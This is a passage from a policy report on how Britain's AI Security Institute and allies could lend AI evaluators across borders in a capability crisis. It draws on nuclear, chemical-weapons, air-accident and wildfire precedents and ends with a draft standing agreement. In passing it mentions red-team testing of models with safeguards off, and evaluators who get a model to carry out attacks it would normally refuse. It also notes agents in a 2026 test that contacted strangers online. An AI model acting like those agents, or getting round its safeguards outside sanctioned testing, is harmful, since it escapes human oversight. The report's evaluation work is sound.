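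RUSI points out that allies that can lose access to American models overnight have more reason to build their own or rely on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. The EU has announced a package to strengthen its technological independence, and a group of British companies that includes BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Neither effort will replace American models soon, but both could eventually reduce Washington's influence.

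The weakness in the British case is that an ally might not report everything it finds. If its testers discovered a flaw in widely used software, its intelligence service might want to keep the flaw secret and use it. Americans could reasonably ask AISI to promise to tell the software's maker, or at least the Americans themselves, about every flaw it found using their models. Britain could ask for the same promise in return. The case for early access is therefore strongest for institutes with good security and a clear duty to disclose, and much weaker for allies in general.

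### Would a legal right to test help?

In the summer of 2026, AISI received almost every frontier model before release, but only under voluntary agreements. In August, Sandle reported for Reuters that Narayan would consider regulation if it might help. A month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth". The argument for a legal right of access is that a company or a foreign government can stop cooperating just when Britain needs it most, and a new law takes too long to pass in a crisis.

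But much depends on how Parliament writes the law. A law that required AISI to test a model before anyone could sell it in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was initially available only to American organisations. A better law would cover every version of the underlying model. Because Fable 5.1 was the same model and was for general use, Anthropic would then have had to give AISI access or keep Fable 5.1 out of Britain.

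Such a law would help a developer refuse a White House request to exclude AISI, because the developer could reply that it would lose the British market if it complied. The law would help much less against a binding American order, because few developers would risk prosecution at home to keep their British customers.

A developer might launch its models later in Britain than elsewhere, which would make defenders there wait for them too. It might also give AISI only what the law required, and a law can't easily specify the close contact with engineers that has helped AISI's testers.

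A limited law would still be worthwhile. It could guarantee AISI a minimum period of access to the underlying model, including a version with safeguards off, while leaving the informal cooperation in place. It should not give AISI the power to fine developers, because companies are likely to share less with testers who can fine them.

### When the home government gains by delay

Two friendly governments can disagree about timing even when both act in good faith. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious weaknesses in American systems, and American agencies fix five a day, so they need 20 days to fix them all. If British testers also have the model, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each day that someone steals their login. The thief would do $10 million of damage in the United States for each weakness still unfixed, and half as much in Britain, where some organisations use the same software.

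British testing also helps both countries. Suppose its findings are worth $0.4 million a day to the United States and $0.8 million a day to Britain. The United States gains from British access on day $t$ only when the expected damage is no greater than the benefit. In millions of dollars, that means:

$$0.001\times10\times(100-5t)\le0.4$$

The United States does better by waiting until day 12. Britain would want access immediately, because its expected damage on the first day is $0.5 million, less than its benefit of $0.8 million.

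For the two countries together, the best date is earlier than the one the United States would choose:

$$0.001\times15\times(100-5t)\le1.2$$

Between days 4 and 12, the United States gains about $1.6 million by keeping Britain out, while Britain loses about $4 million. Britain could therefore offer, for instance, to lend evaluators to the American review in return for access on day 4. Both would be better off if this help were worth more than $1.6 million to the United States and cost Britain less than $4 million.

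Better security would have a similar effect. If AISI halved the chance of a theft to 1 in 2,000, the United States would want to let it in on day 4 without any other concession. Doubling the value of British findings to the United States would have the same result. The United States would also want to let AISI in earlier if British testers helped to fix the American systems faster.

However, delay may benefit the home government in ways unrelated to repairs. Its companies may gain a commercial lead, or its intelligence agencies may want to use the weaknesses abroad before other countries fix them. Suppose these advantages are worth $0.5 million a day. The United States would then never give the British access, even after it had fixed all 100 weaknesses, because excluding them would always be worth more than the $0.4 million benefit of British testing.

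The real values are unknown, and a government would struggle to estimate the damage from a theft. But the example suggests it would be useful for an excluded ally to ask when the hold will end. A government that only wants to repair its systems should be able to give a date, or at least say what still needs fixing. If it won't do either, the ally has reason to suspect another motive. The White House gave a security reason in September 2026 but, as far as is publicly known, no end date.

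### Would an ally believe an American summary?

While a hold lasts, the home government could offer its ally a summary of its own tests. The ally would then have to decide how far to trust a government with a stake in the model.

Suppose the ally initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. An impartial tester would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 10% of the time. If that tester calls the model safe, the ally should lower its estimate to 10%. Now suppose the report comes from a home government that wants to sell the model abroad and would call a safe model safe 98% of the time and a dangerous one safe 50% of the time. After the same report, the ally should still think there is a 34% chance that the model is dangerous.

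A warning from that government would be very convincing because it goes against the government's commercial interest. After it, the ally should put the chance of danger at 96%, compared with 90% after a warning from the impartial tester.

The ally may not know whether the home government has more reason to understate a model's dangers or to exaggerate them. Washington wants American companies to sell their products, which is a reason to understate the dangers, but officials who want to keep a model from foreigners have a reason to exaggerate them. The two motives could affect different reports on the same model. RUSI notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking government stakes in AI companies, as the United States did with 10% of the chipmaker Intel. If that happened, the American government would be judging the safety of products from which it hoped to profit.

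Britain also has interests that could bias its evaluations, though it might seem more neutral than the United States. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker", partly because it does not belong to either AI superpower. But AISI could lose access to models. It published an embarrassing report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in August, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks. There is no evidence that the report caused the decision, but a tester who fears losing access might write a milder report next time. If the planned British frontier model succeeds, Britain will also have a domestic competitor to protect.

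The ally can trust a summary more if it can check part of it. Suppose the United States reports the results of 100 test runs, and the ally picks 20 at random and asks to read the full transcripts. If the summary misreported ten of the 100 runs, the ally would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. The ally would still have to trust that the transcripts were genuine and that the tests were good ones. A cleared liaison officer could read the transcripts in Washington to protect the most sensitive details.

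Agreement between governments with different interests would be more convincing still. If American officials who wanted to export a model and EU officials who were wary of American companies both concluded that the model could not break into a hospital network, a third country could be fairly confident in that conclusion. But the EU can only provide that second opinion if it also has access to the model.

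## How other fields lend experts across borders

Governments already lend each other specialists after radiation leaks, poisonings, plane crashes and wildfires. They agreed on many of the terms in advance to reduce what officials must negotiate during an emergency. The terms cover questions that an AI loan would also raise, such as who directs a visiting team and what the visitors may say afterwards. But these arrangements mostly assume that the government asking for help controls what the experts examine. In a capability crisis, the experts usually need to examine an American company's model on the company's own servers, and the model may also be useful as a weapon.

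### Nuclear accidents: who directs the visitors

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a treaty on emergency help. Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), published by the Centre for International Law, a government can ask any other member for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. A member that is asked must "promptly decide" whether it can help, but it may say no. Each member must also name a contact point that is available at all times. Such a contact point could have helped Australia in September 2026, when OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unread for about 36 hours.

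Unless the two governments agree otherwise, the government that asked for help directs the overall work on its territory. The lending government names a leader to take charge of its staff and equipment and supervise them directly. For example, the host government can decide which hillside to survey, while the visiting team's leader decides how to survey it safely.

This arrangement would suit a visiting team of AI evaluators better than an ordinary secondment, in which the borrower directs each expert. For example, the borrower could ask whether a model can break into its hospitals' software, while the team's leader would choose the tests and could stop an agent that began to misbehave.

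Both governments must protect any confidential information they receive and use it only for the agreed assistance. The lender must also try to coordinate with the host before telling the public about its work. These terms are sensible, but AI institutes should loosen the restriction on use. On a strict reading, AISI could not use what it learned on a loan to improve its own tests, and that knowledge is one of the main things a lender gains.

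A lender can help for free or ask for its costs back. When it decides, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. An AI agreement could make a similar allowance for countries without a frontier developer.

Visiting staff whom the host has accepted are immune from arrest and lawsuits in the host country over acts done as part of their duties. The host also agrees not to sue the lender for damage, takes over claims that other people bring against the lender, and compensates the lender if staff die or are injured. The terms on damage and compensation do not apply to wilful misconduct.

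Members can opt out of much of this protection when they join, and some may exclude cases of gross negligence. A lender therefore has to check which terms the host has accepted. The protection also covers only damage on the host's territory or in areas it controls. In AISI's July 2026 test, the agents contacted strangers on the internet, who could have been anywhere, so a loan of AI testers would need a broader clause.

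### What a register of experts can promise

The convention asks members to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which experts and equipment they could lend, and on what terms. The agency keeps these offers in its Response and Assistance Network. The IAEA's *International assistance* describes the network's members as "capable and willing" to provide specialised help on request. The network had 34 member states around 2019, according to PreventionWeb. PreventionWeb also described an exercise in which 15 of the agency's responders worked for three days and nights.

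A place on the register does not guarantee that help will come. REAC/TS, an American team that specialises in radiation injuries, joined the network as a group that could travel to emergencies, but the US National Nuclear Security Administration had to approve each foreign deployment, according to REAC/TS's *Response Assistance Network (RANET) Asset*. A register of AI evaluators would have the same limit, but it would save time because a borrowing government would know before asking which institute had biologists and which had network specialists.

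A radiation accident in Georgia shows how quickly foreign experts can arrive and how long the work can then take. In December 2001, three men gathering firewood near the village of Lia found two hot metal objects and used them to keep warm. They were powerful radioactive sources from abandoned Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January 2002, and the agency sent experts within days. A Georgian crew recovered the sources in early February, with foreign advice, after preparing a shielded container and a plan that limited each man's exposure to seconds.

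Expert advice arrived quickly, though the full job took a month. A capability crisis might follow the same pattern, with useful advice by phone on the first day and thorough tests much later. But the Georgian government controlled the hillside, and anyone with the right instrument could measure the radiation. A government worried about a closed American model has no site it can let a visiting team into. The convention asks other members to help experts and equipment pass through their territory, but it doesn't require them to give those experts access to a company's laboratory.

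### Chemical weapons: the Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in Salisbury, England. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain had its own chemists, but it was accusing Russia of attempted murder and wanted other governments to believe its evidence, so it turned to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention.

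| Date in 2018 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Attack in Salisbury |
| 8 March | Britain notifies the OPCW |
| 14–16 March | Britain requests help and circulates its formal letter |
| 19 March | Advance team arrives |
| 21–23 March | Full team visits and takes samples to the OPCW laboratory |
| 11 April | Britain receives the report |
| 12 April | OPCW publishes a summary and sends member states the full report |

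The report came about four weeks after the request, and analysis took most of that time. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) describes how the team collected its own samples from the victims and the places where they might have been exposed to the poison. It sent the environmental samples to two laboratories and the blood samples to two others. The team also took portions of the samples Britain had already collected, so it could check the British analysis.

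All four laboratories found the nerve agent. Britain's statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (2018), added that the team used only its own equipment, which ruled out contamination by the British. An allied evaluator who wants to be believed should likewise bring their own test questions and grading software.

### A public summary and a restricted report

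The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) has 12 short paragraphs. It confirms Britain's identification of the chemical and reports that the substance was very pure, but leaves out its name and structure, which are in the classified full report. Anyone could therefore learn that Britain's chemists were right without learning anything that might help them make the poison.

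Britain controlled who else could read the full report, and asked the OPCW to send it to every member state "without any redaction or amendment". That included Russia, the state Britain was accusing, so critics could not easily accuse Britain of showing the evidence only to its allies.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explains that the organisation withholds laboratories' reports even from member states, to protect the laboratories' identities. AI institutes that share their findings in tiers could likewise withhold the raw transcripts.

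Withholding the raw results also left room for a misleading claim. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a chemical used to make BZ, to check the quality of the analysis. Two laboratories had correctly reported the chemical. A government that asks a second team to grade AI transcripts could include a few runs with known results to check the grading. It should record these controls in the report, as the OPCW did, in case someone later mistakes one for a finding.

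The Russian embassy in London had already said that Russia would accept the OPCW's results only if Russian experts took part. Britain refused. Its delegation to the OPCW argued in *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2018) that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not require a victim to investigate jointly with the likely perpetrator. An independent test can persuade undecided governments, but it may do little to persuade one that would lose by accepting the result. The OPCW also identified only the chemical, so Britain had to make its own case for who had used it.

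The OPCW's next visit to Britain shows how much the timing can vary. Britain asked for help on 13 July, after a woman died and a man fell seriously ill in nearby Amesbury. Five days later, the OPCW (2018) announced that its team had finished its initial work and left. But its second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) is dated 4 September, 53 days after the request, even though the chemical was the same as in Salisbury.

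This method would work well for an open-weight model, because every laboratory can test an identical copy. A visiting team cannot take a closed model home, because a copy of the weights can do everything the original can, whereas the traces of nerve agent on a swab are too small to use as a weapon. The chemists also had the narrower task of identifying a chemical, on which two good laboratories should agree. Two good AI teams may well report different scores for the same model.

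### Air accidents: the maker's country gets a seat

Investigators of a plane crash often need help from the manufacturer, whose own mistakes may have caused it. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), part of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, sets out how they work together. ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The country where the plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and other countries can join it on different terms:

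| Country's connection to the crash | Whom it may appoint | What that person may see |
|---|---|---|
| It designed or manufactured the aircraft | An accredited representative, with advisers from the manufacturer | All relevant evidence, the recorder data and the discussions of the cause |
| It lent experts, facilities or information on request | An accredited representative, with advisers | The same, but the lead country may limit access to the matters it helped with |
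| Its citizens died or suffered serious injuries | An expert | The crash site, facts cleared for release, news of progress and the final report |

The manufacturer's engineers take part as advisers, supervised by their government's representative. This gives investigators the company's knowledge without giving the company separate representation. The country of design or manufacture must appoint a representative if the lead country asks it to take part and the plane weighs more than 2,250 kilograms.

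A country that supplies experts on request gains the right to take part, and so gets access to evidence. This rule is worth copying for AI evaluators, because Britain would have a stronger reason to lend them to the United States if it were guaranteed access to the results.

Representatives and their advisers must give the lead country all the relevant information they have. They may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without that country's express consent, and other countries may not pass on the draft report. ICAO also recommends that countries agree on limits to disclosure before they exchange information.

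But representatives may report to their own governments so that those governments can act on safety. If an American representative learns of a faulty part, US officials can arrange repairs at home before the final report is public. A lent AI evaluator needs the same exception. A British tester in Washington, for example, should be able to tell London which hospital software to update. Otherwise, a confidentiality rule could leave the lending country's citizens exposed to a danger its tester had found.

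The lead country must also keep its investigation separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability, which encourages witnesses and companies to speak openly. A developer would probably be franker with a visiting evaluator under a similar rule, but a regulator such as the EU's AI Office would be reluctant to give up evidence of a violation.

### Air India flight 171

An Air India flight to London crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. The plane was a Boeing 787 with GE engines, so the United States had a right to take part in the investigation. An American team with staff from Boeing, GE and the Federal Aviation Administration arrived on 15 June, according to the Indian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025).

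Searchers had found both flight recorders by 16 June, but both were damaged. The most useful loan may have been an identical recorder and some cables from the Americans, which arrived on 23 June. The next day, Indian investigators fitted the borrowed recorder with the surviving memory unit from one of the damaged ones and recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of sound. The aircraft's other recorder was too badly damaged to read in the usual way.

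India had its own laboratory and investigators, and needed only one piece of equipment. A government with competent AI testers might similarly ask its ally for a simulated network or a set of grading rules instead of people.

Britain also sent a team, since British citizens had died, but the UK AAIB's *AAIB Update* shows that Britain had only "Expert" status. The Tribune's *UK reviews Air India crash report, questions linger over fuel cutoff* explains that this status did not allow Britain to take part directly or see sensitive data. The United States had far better access because the manufacturers were based there.

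The full investigation has taken much longer than the first exchange of help. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) attributed the delay partly to engine analysis by GE. In November 2026, 17 months after the crash, India told its Supreme Court that the final report needed another two to three weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). ICAO's rules allow for such delays and recommend a preliminary report within 30 days. Thirty days is fast for a crash but too slow for most capability crises.

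The comparison with AI fails because a different country holds the evidence. India had the wreckage, so the United States needed India's permission to examine it. A closed AI model stays with its American developer, so the ally needs permission. Copying the rights that Annex 13 gives the manufacturer's country would therefore mostly help a country that already has the model. An AI agreement would need to give countries in Britain's position much more than "Expert" status.

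The Chicago Convention also covers only civil aircraft. Governments exempted their military planes, so they never had to agree to let foreign investigators examine a fighter jet. Frontier models are harder to separate into civilian and military kinds.

### Wildfires: recognising each other's qualifications

The United States and Canada have had a reciprocal firefighting arrangement since 1982, and the United States exchanges crews with Australia and New Zealand. The countries' fire services accept one another's qualifications. An American firefighter carries a "red card" that lists the jobs they are qualified to do. When Australia asks for a division supervisor, the American agency certifies that the person it sends can do the job, and the Australians do not retrain or re-examine them.

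Fire services can lend staff across borders because they organise their response to large fires in similar ways and know roughly which jobs match between countries. Visitors still need a briefing on local vegetation, radio procedures and safety rules. AI institutes have no equivalent way to match jobs. A borrower that asks for a "cyber evaluator" might get someone who writes test questions when it needed someone who can get a model to carry out an attack it would normally refuse.

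Institutes could agree on a short list of jobs and the evidence needed to certify someone for each, such as having run a full agent evaluation on a recent model. The certificates should expire quickly, because an evaluator who has not worked on a frontier model for a year may be badly out of date, whereas experience with large fires stays useful for years.

American law also covers liability when countries lend each other firefighters. The Wildfire Suppression Assistance Act of 1989 lets the agriculture and interior secretaries sign agreements with foreign fire services. Each side must waive claims against the other for damage, injury or death resulting from the help. Congress later authorised agreements that treat visiting firefighters as employees of the host country if someone sues over their work. The host accepts liability for what they do, claimants must seek compensation under its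 laws, and nobody may sue the country that sent them.

A firefighter lent to another country can light a controlled burn on a supervisor's orders without worrying about a lawsuit at home. A fire crew usually does damage only near the fire, so the host country's law covers most of the likely victims. A lent AI tester needs similar protection, but an AI agent may harm someone in a country that has not signed the lending agreement.

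In early August 2018, almost 140 fire specialists from Australia and New Zealand arrived in Boise, Idaho, for a briefing before joining crews in the western states. They came for about six weeks. Many were supervisors and specialists in aircraft or heavy machinery, whom the Americans found harder to replace than ordinary firefighters. In December 2019, American specialists went to Australia during severe fires there.

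The main weakness of this comparison is that allied countries may need their AI evaluators at the same time. Those two firefighter deployments took place in August, when it is winter in Australia and its fire services could spare people. If two countries each had emergencies in one week out of ten, independently of each other, a borrower would find the lender busy only 10% of the time. But a new AI model can alarm both countries in the same week. Firefighters also don't need a company's consent or a security clearance, because nobody owns a wildfire and firefighting methods aren't secret.

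### Inspecting a private site with military secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections of both privately owned and militarily valuable sites. OPCW inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, whether it belongs to a company or the army. The inspected government must let the inspectors in, but rules known as managed access allow it to limit what they see.

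A state undergoing a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening all of them. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and that limit would be short enough for a capability crisis.

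An AI version could add agreed limits on testing at the developer's premises. Foreign evaluators would leave with answers to agreed questions, such as whether the model completed an attack on a standard network. Government officials could check the transcripts for military secrets before the evaluators took any home.

The evaluators would lose useful detail, such as how close each attack came to working. The procedure is also unproven, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments needed more than a decade to negotiate the convention, even though most of them wanted to get rid of chemical weapons. The United States wants to keep and use its frontier models, so it has much less reason to accept foreign inspectors.

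## How long a loan would take and what could be agreed in advance

Governments that lend each other firefighters or chemical inspectors agreed on most of the terms years in advance. A government that wanted to borrow AI evaluators today would have to negotiate those terms as its deadline approached. Whether the evaluators could arrive in time depends on how long each step takes and which steps can overlap.

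### Seven steps

A loan of evaluators involves up to seven steps:

1. The borrower asks for help and the lender agrees.
2. The home government gives permission, or at least drops any objection.
3. The developer consents.
4. The evaluators get a clearance or permission to visit, if they need one.
5. Technical staff set up accounts, test software and secure computers.
6. The evaluators test the model.
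7. The lender checks the findings and releases them to the borrower.

If each step waits for the one before it, the durations add up. But British officials could write to Washington, the developer and the borrower's embassy on the same morning. Steps 2, 3 and 4 would then overlap, and only the slowest of them would affect the total. Let $r$ be the days for the request, $h$ for the home government, $d$ for the developer, $v$ for the visit, $s$ for set-up, $t$ for testing and $f$ for releasing the findings:

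$$T_{\text{sequence}}=r+h+d+v+s+t+f$$

$$T_{\text{parallel}}=r+\max(h,d,v)+s+t+f$$

Suppose the home government takes 17 days, the developer five and the visit seven. The total is 29 days if these steps run in sequence and 17 if they run in parallel. If the developer answered in one day instead of five, the borrower would save four days in sequence but none in parallel.

A cautious developer might refuse to answer until it knew what Washington wanted. Its five days would then follow Washington's 17, even if the British had sent both letters at once.

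### How long each step has taken

The best evidence on timing is about how long the tests themselves take. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its V4 model in late April, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). By 1 May, about a week later, CAISI (2026) had published results on nine benchmarks in five subjects.

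Broader assessments have taken longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the model's release. It also covers how easily an attacker can hijack the model when it works as an agent, and whether its safeguards block dangerous requests. The centre's assessment of the next model, GLM-5.3, came out 34 days after release. A week therefore seems realistic for a narrow question, and three to five weeks for a broad one.

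All four models were Chinese, and the testers did not need Washington to give them access. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its set-up for mistakes. AISI would not need its own servers to test a closed American model, but it would need the developer to give it an account, preferably with the safeguards turned off.

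Permission from the home government is much harder to predict. Commerce took 14 days to loosen the June export controls even for selected organisations, although more than 100 security researchers had objected, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The White House's hold on British access that autumn lasted 17 days by the usual count. American agencies may also want to finish their own review first, and the June order allows up to 30 days for that.

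If Commerce required an export licence again, the wait could be much longer. A July letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) gives the average processing time as 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. By law, BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The 62-day average is probably a better guide for Britain than the survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, in which 56% of exporters reported average waits of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave usable answers, those with bad experiences had more reason to reply, and the survey could not separate licences for allies from licences for countries of concern.

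BIS has a faster channel for urgent cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* (2026) explains that an exporter can ask for priority when a licence is urgently needed for American national security or to protect life and property. The examples include exports that support allies' military operations. A developer could argue that testing a threat to hospitals qualifies, but it would have to be willing to apply.

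### A 14-day deadline

Imagine that a mid-sized ally learns of a closed American model that appears able to take over hospital networks. The developer has released it only to selected partners. The ally's health minister has 14 days to decide whether hospitals should disconnect some of their systems until they can install updates. The ally has good security staff, but none has tested a frontier model.

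AISI tested the model before its release and is willing to help, but its access has since ended. Washington has asked the developer to keep allies out for now. Britain could help in four ways:

- It could send evaluators to the ally's capital to test the model there.
- Its evaluators could test the model remotely from London.
- It could lend its tools to the ally's own staff, who would run the tests.
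- It could pass on what AISI found before the release.

The table gives the days for each.

| Step | People | Remote access | Tools | Findings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Assumption (OpenAI's email to Australia went unread for 36 hours) |
| Home-government permission | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | The autumn 2026 hold |
| Developer consent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Assumption |
| Visit | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The full OPCW team reached Salisbury a week after Britain's request |
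| Set-up | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Assumption |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Assumption |
| Checking and release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Assumption |
| **Total in sequence** | **40** | **31** | **36** | **9** | |
| **Total in parallel** | **28** | **26** | **31** | **9** | |

The last three steps of the remote test add up to seven days, the time the two institutes needed for Kimi K3. The split between the steps is a guess. Visitors would need longer to set up in an unfamiliar office, and the ally's staff would need longer still to learn AISI's tools. The estimate of five days for the developer assumes that the company already works with AISI and wants to help. The EU spent months negotiating with Anthropic, so five days could be far too few.

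Only the findings arrive before the deadline. Sharing them requires no new access to the model, so Washington's hold does not delay them, though the developer may still want to check what AISI passes on. The minister may not learn from them whether the model can break into the software the ally's hospitals use. But if AISI has already seen the model take over a weakly defended network, the minister has good reason to disconnect the weakest systems.

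A remote test could finish by day 14 only if Washington and the developer both agreed within five days, because the request takes two days and the work takes seven. AISI could help somewhat by phoning the ally after two days of testing instead of waiting for a checked report.

Britain could also send its tools to Washington. CAISI may already have the model, and its staff know AISI's software because they rebuilt ExploitBench to run on Inspect earlier in the year. If they worked as fast as AISI's staff, the ally could have scores in about nine days without anyone giving a foreigner access to the model, but it would have to trust the scores without checking them.

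### Which delay to remove first

Most of the delay in the three slower routes comes from getting the home government's permission. The next table shows how the parallel totals change if the governments settle some steps before the crisis.

| Settled beforehand | People | Remote access | Tools | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 26 | 31 | 9 |
| Developer consent only | 28 | 26 | 31 | 4 |
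| Home-government permission only | 18 | 14 | 19 | 9 |
| Both | 18 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Both, and the visit (two days for travel) | 13 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

If the ally settles only the developer's consent in advance, it gets findings five days sooner but saves no time on a new test, which still has to wait for Washington's permission. If it settles only Washington's permission, a remote test finishes 12 days sooner, on the last day before the decision. With both settled, the results arrive on day 9 and the minister has time to ask questions.

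Sending people is still slower than remote testing, even with every permission in place. It makes sense when the test needs the ally's secret information or equipment that the ally cannot connect to the internet. Otherwise the British evaluators would do better to test remotely from London.

These results depend heavily on Washington taking 17 days to answer. If an export licence took the 2025 average of 62 days, a remote test would take 71 days. If Washington answered within five days, the developer would matter just as much. The ally also has to keep its question narrow, because an assessment as broad as the one of GLM-5.2 would take about 24 days, including the request, even if every permission were already settled.

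### Proposals for emergency cooperation

Several organisations have proposed ways for governments to respond together to AI emergencies, some through the International Network. One of the most specific proposals is in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), written after xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Many governments reacted within days, but each acted separately and none could act for the others.

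Just Security proposed a permanent Rapid Response Network of national AI safety institutes. Its members would make binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Major economies would also sign notification agreements, similar to nuclear hotlines, that oblige each government to respond as far as its own laws allow. The proposal does not cover access to models, and it applies once harm has occurred. A capability crisis may not have caused harm yet, so the members would have to count an alarming test result as an incident.

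The proposed network would include China, which would help if the alarming model were Chinese but could make the United States less willing to share anything about its own models. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* notes that Washington and its allies might resist Chinese membership of the existing Network. IAPS also describes a possible leadership group, with permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and temporary places for others. Such a small group could start an emergency response faster than ten members could, but a borrower might then need approval from the government blocking its access.

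*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that the Network agree on protocols for sharing data, evaluating models jointly and communicating in an emergency. It also suggests that some institutes could specialise in responding to incidents.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) covers more of the steps. The company wants governments to name national contact points, set up secure channels and hold cross-border exercises. It also wants evaluators' qualifications to be compatible and governments to recognise each other's assessments when the methods are equivalent. An ally that had agreed to recognise AISI's results could act on them without repeating the test. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such agreements, because developers would rather not repeat tests for each government, but the agreements would still save time.

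Microsoft also argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release. Such testing could matter more in a crisis than the contact points, since the fastest loan in the example was possible only because AISI had already tested the model.

In the example, better contact points and channels would mainly shorten the request and the release of findings, which take four of the 26 days for a remote test. Waiting for Washington takes up most of the other 22 days. The proposals would therefore help most with passing on findings, and would need to be combined with an agreement on access.

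Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) makes a general case for preparing early. It considers global coordination on AI close to impossible at present and expects rapid progress only once the consequences of inaction become too severe. Elsewhere, Chatham House observes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". It recommends protocols that institutions can activate without waiting for states to agree, and gives the example of the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements, which could be extended to financial shocks caused by AI. Testing institutes could prepare in the same way for whatever they have authority over, such as lending software, but access to American models would still depend on the American government.

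### A draft standing agreement

Britain, the United States and a few likely borrowers could sign a standing agreement, with a separate letter from each developer. Each clause should remove a particular delay:

| Clause | What the parties would agree | Delay it removes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A minister states the decision, the deadline and the missing evidence, and the lender replies within 24 hours | About one of the two days for the request |
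| Licence exception | Named institutes may use covered models, and Washington must justify any hold | The 17 days for home-government permission |
| Developer consent | The developer agrees now to testing and to the release of summaries | The five days for its consent |
| Named evaluators | The parties recognise clearances and approve visits in advance | Five of the seven days for the visit |
| Tiers of findings | Officials decide beforehand what AISI may send at once | Up to two days before the first warning |
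| Liability | The parties decide who pays for damage and who can stop a test | Any extra days for legal negotiations |
| Exercises | The parties rehearse twice a year with a real deadline | Part of the set-up |

If the request took one day and every permission were already settled, a remote test would take about eight days, and a summary of earlier findings could arrive within a day or two.

A minister's written statement is a better trigger for the emergency terms than a benchmark score, because it requires the borrower to say what it needs to know. Models broke records on AISI's simulated networks several times in 2026, often in ordinary releases, so a record score doesn't necessarily mean there is a crisis. A score would also miss a surprise in a field that has no benchmark. To discourage frivolous requests, the terms could expire after 30 days, and the lender could remain free to refuse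 to send people. The lender would still have to answer the request and send any summary it already had.

The borrower also needs someone to call at night. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November want alert systems to build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cyber security, according to the text published by the Dutch government. This is sensible because a national cyber centre is more likely than a new AI institute to have staff on duty at the weekend.

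Even with a licence exception that overrode private letters to developers, the US government would want some way to stop access when it was seriously worried. The agreement could let one official suspend access for up to 72 hours. To extend the hold, a cabinet secretary would have to give reasons and an end date in writing. If the hold lasted the full 72 hours, a remote test would still finish on day 11.

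The developer's letter should cover models not yet built, at least in general terms, and set out how the developer will open an account with reduced safeguards. Otherwise the parties could have permission on the first day but wait a week for engineers to create a login. The developer should also name a person who can fix technical problems during the test.

A list of about a dozen evaluators would allow for illness, holidays and people who were busy with Britain's own emergency. It should record what each person can do, so that a borrower that needs a network specialist does not wait three days and get a biologist. The list should also include people from other institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that institutes might specialise, for example one in how models work internally and another in biology. Any evaluator without a security clearance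 should apply for one when they join the list, because even a British Security Check has a target time of 25 days.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. Case-by-case decisions take longest in a crisis, so officials should keep that category small. If they agreed on the categories in advance, staff could write the first summary of the findings during the test instead of after it.

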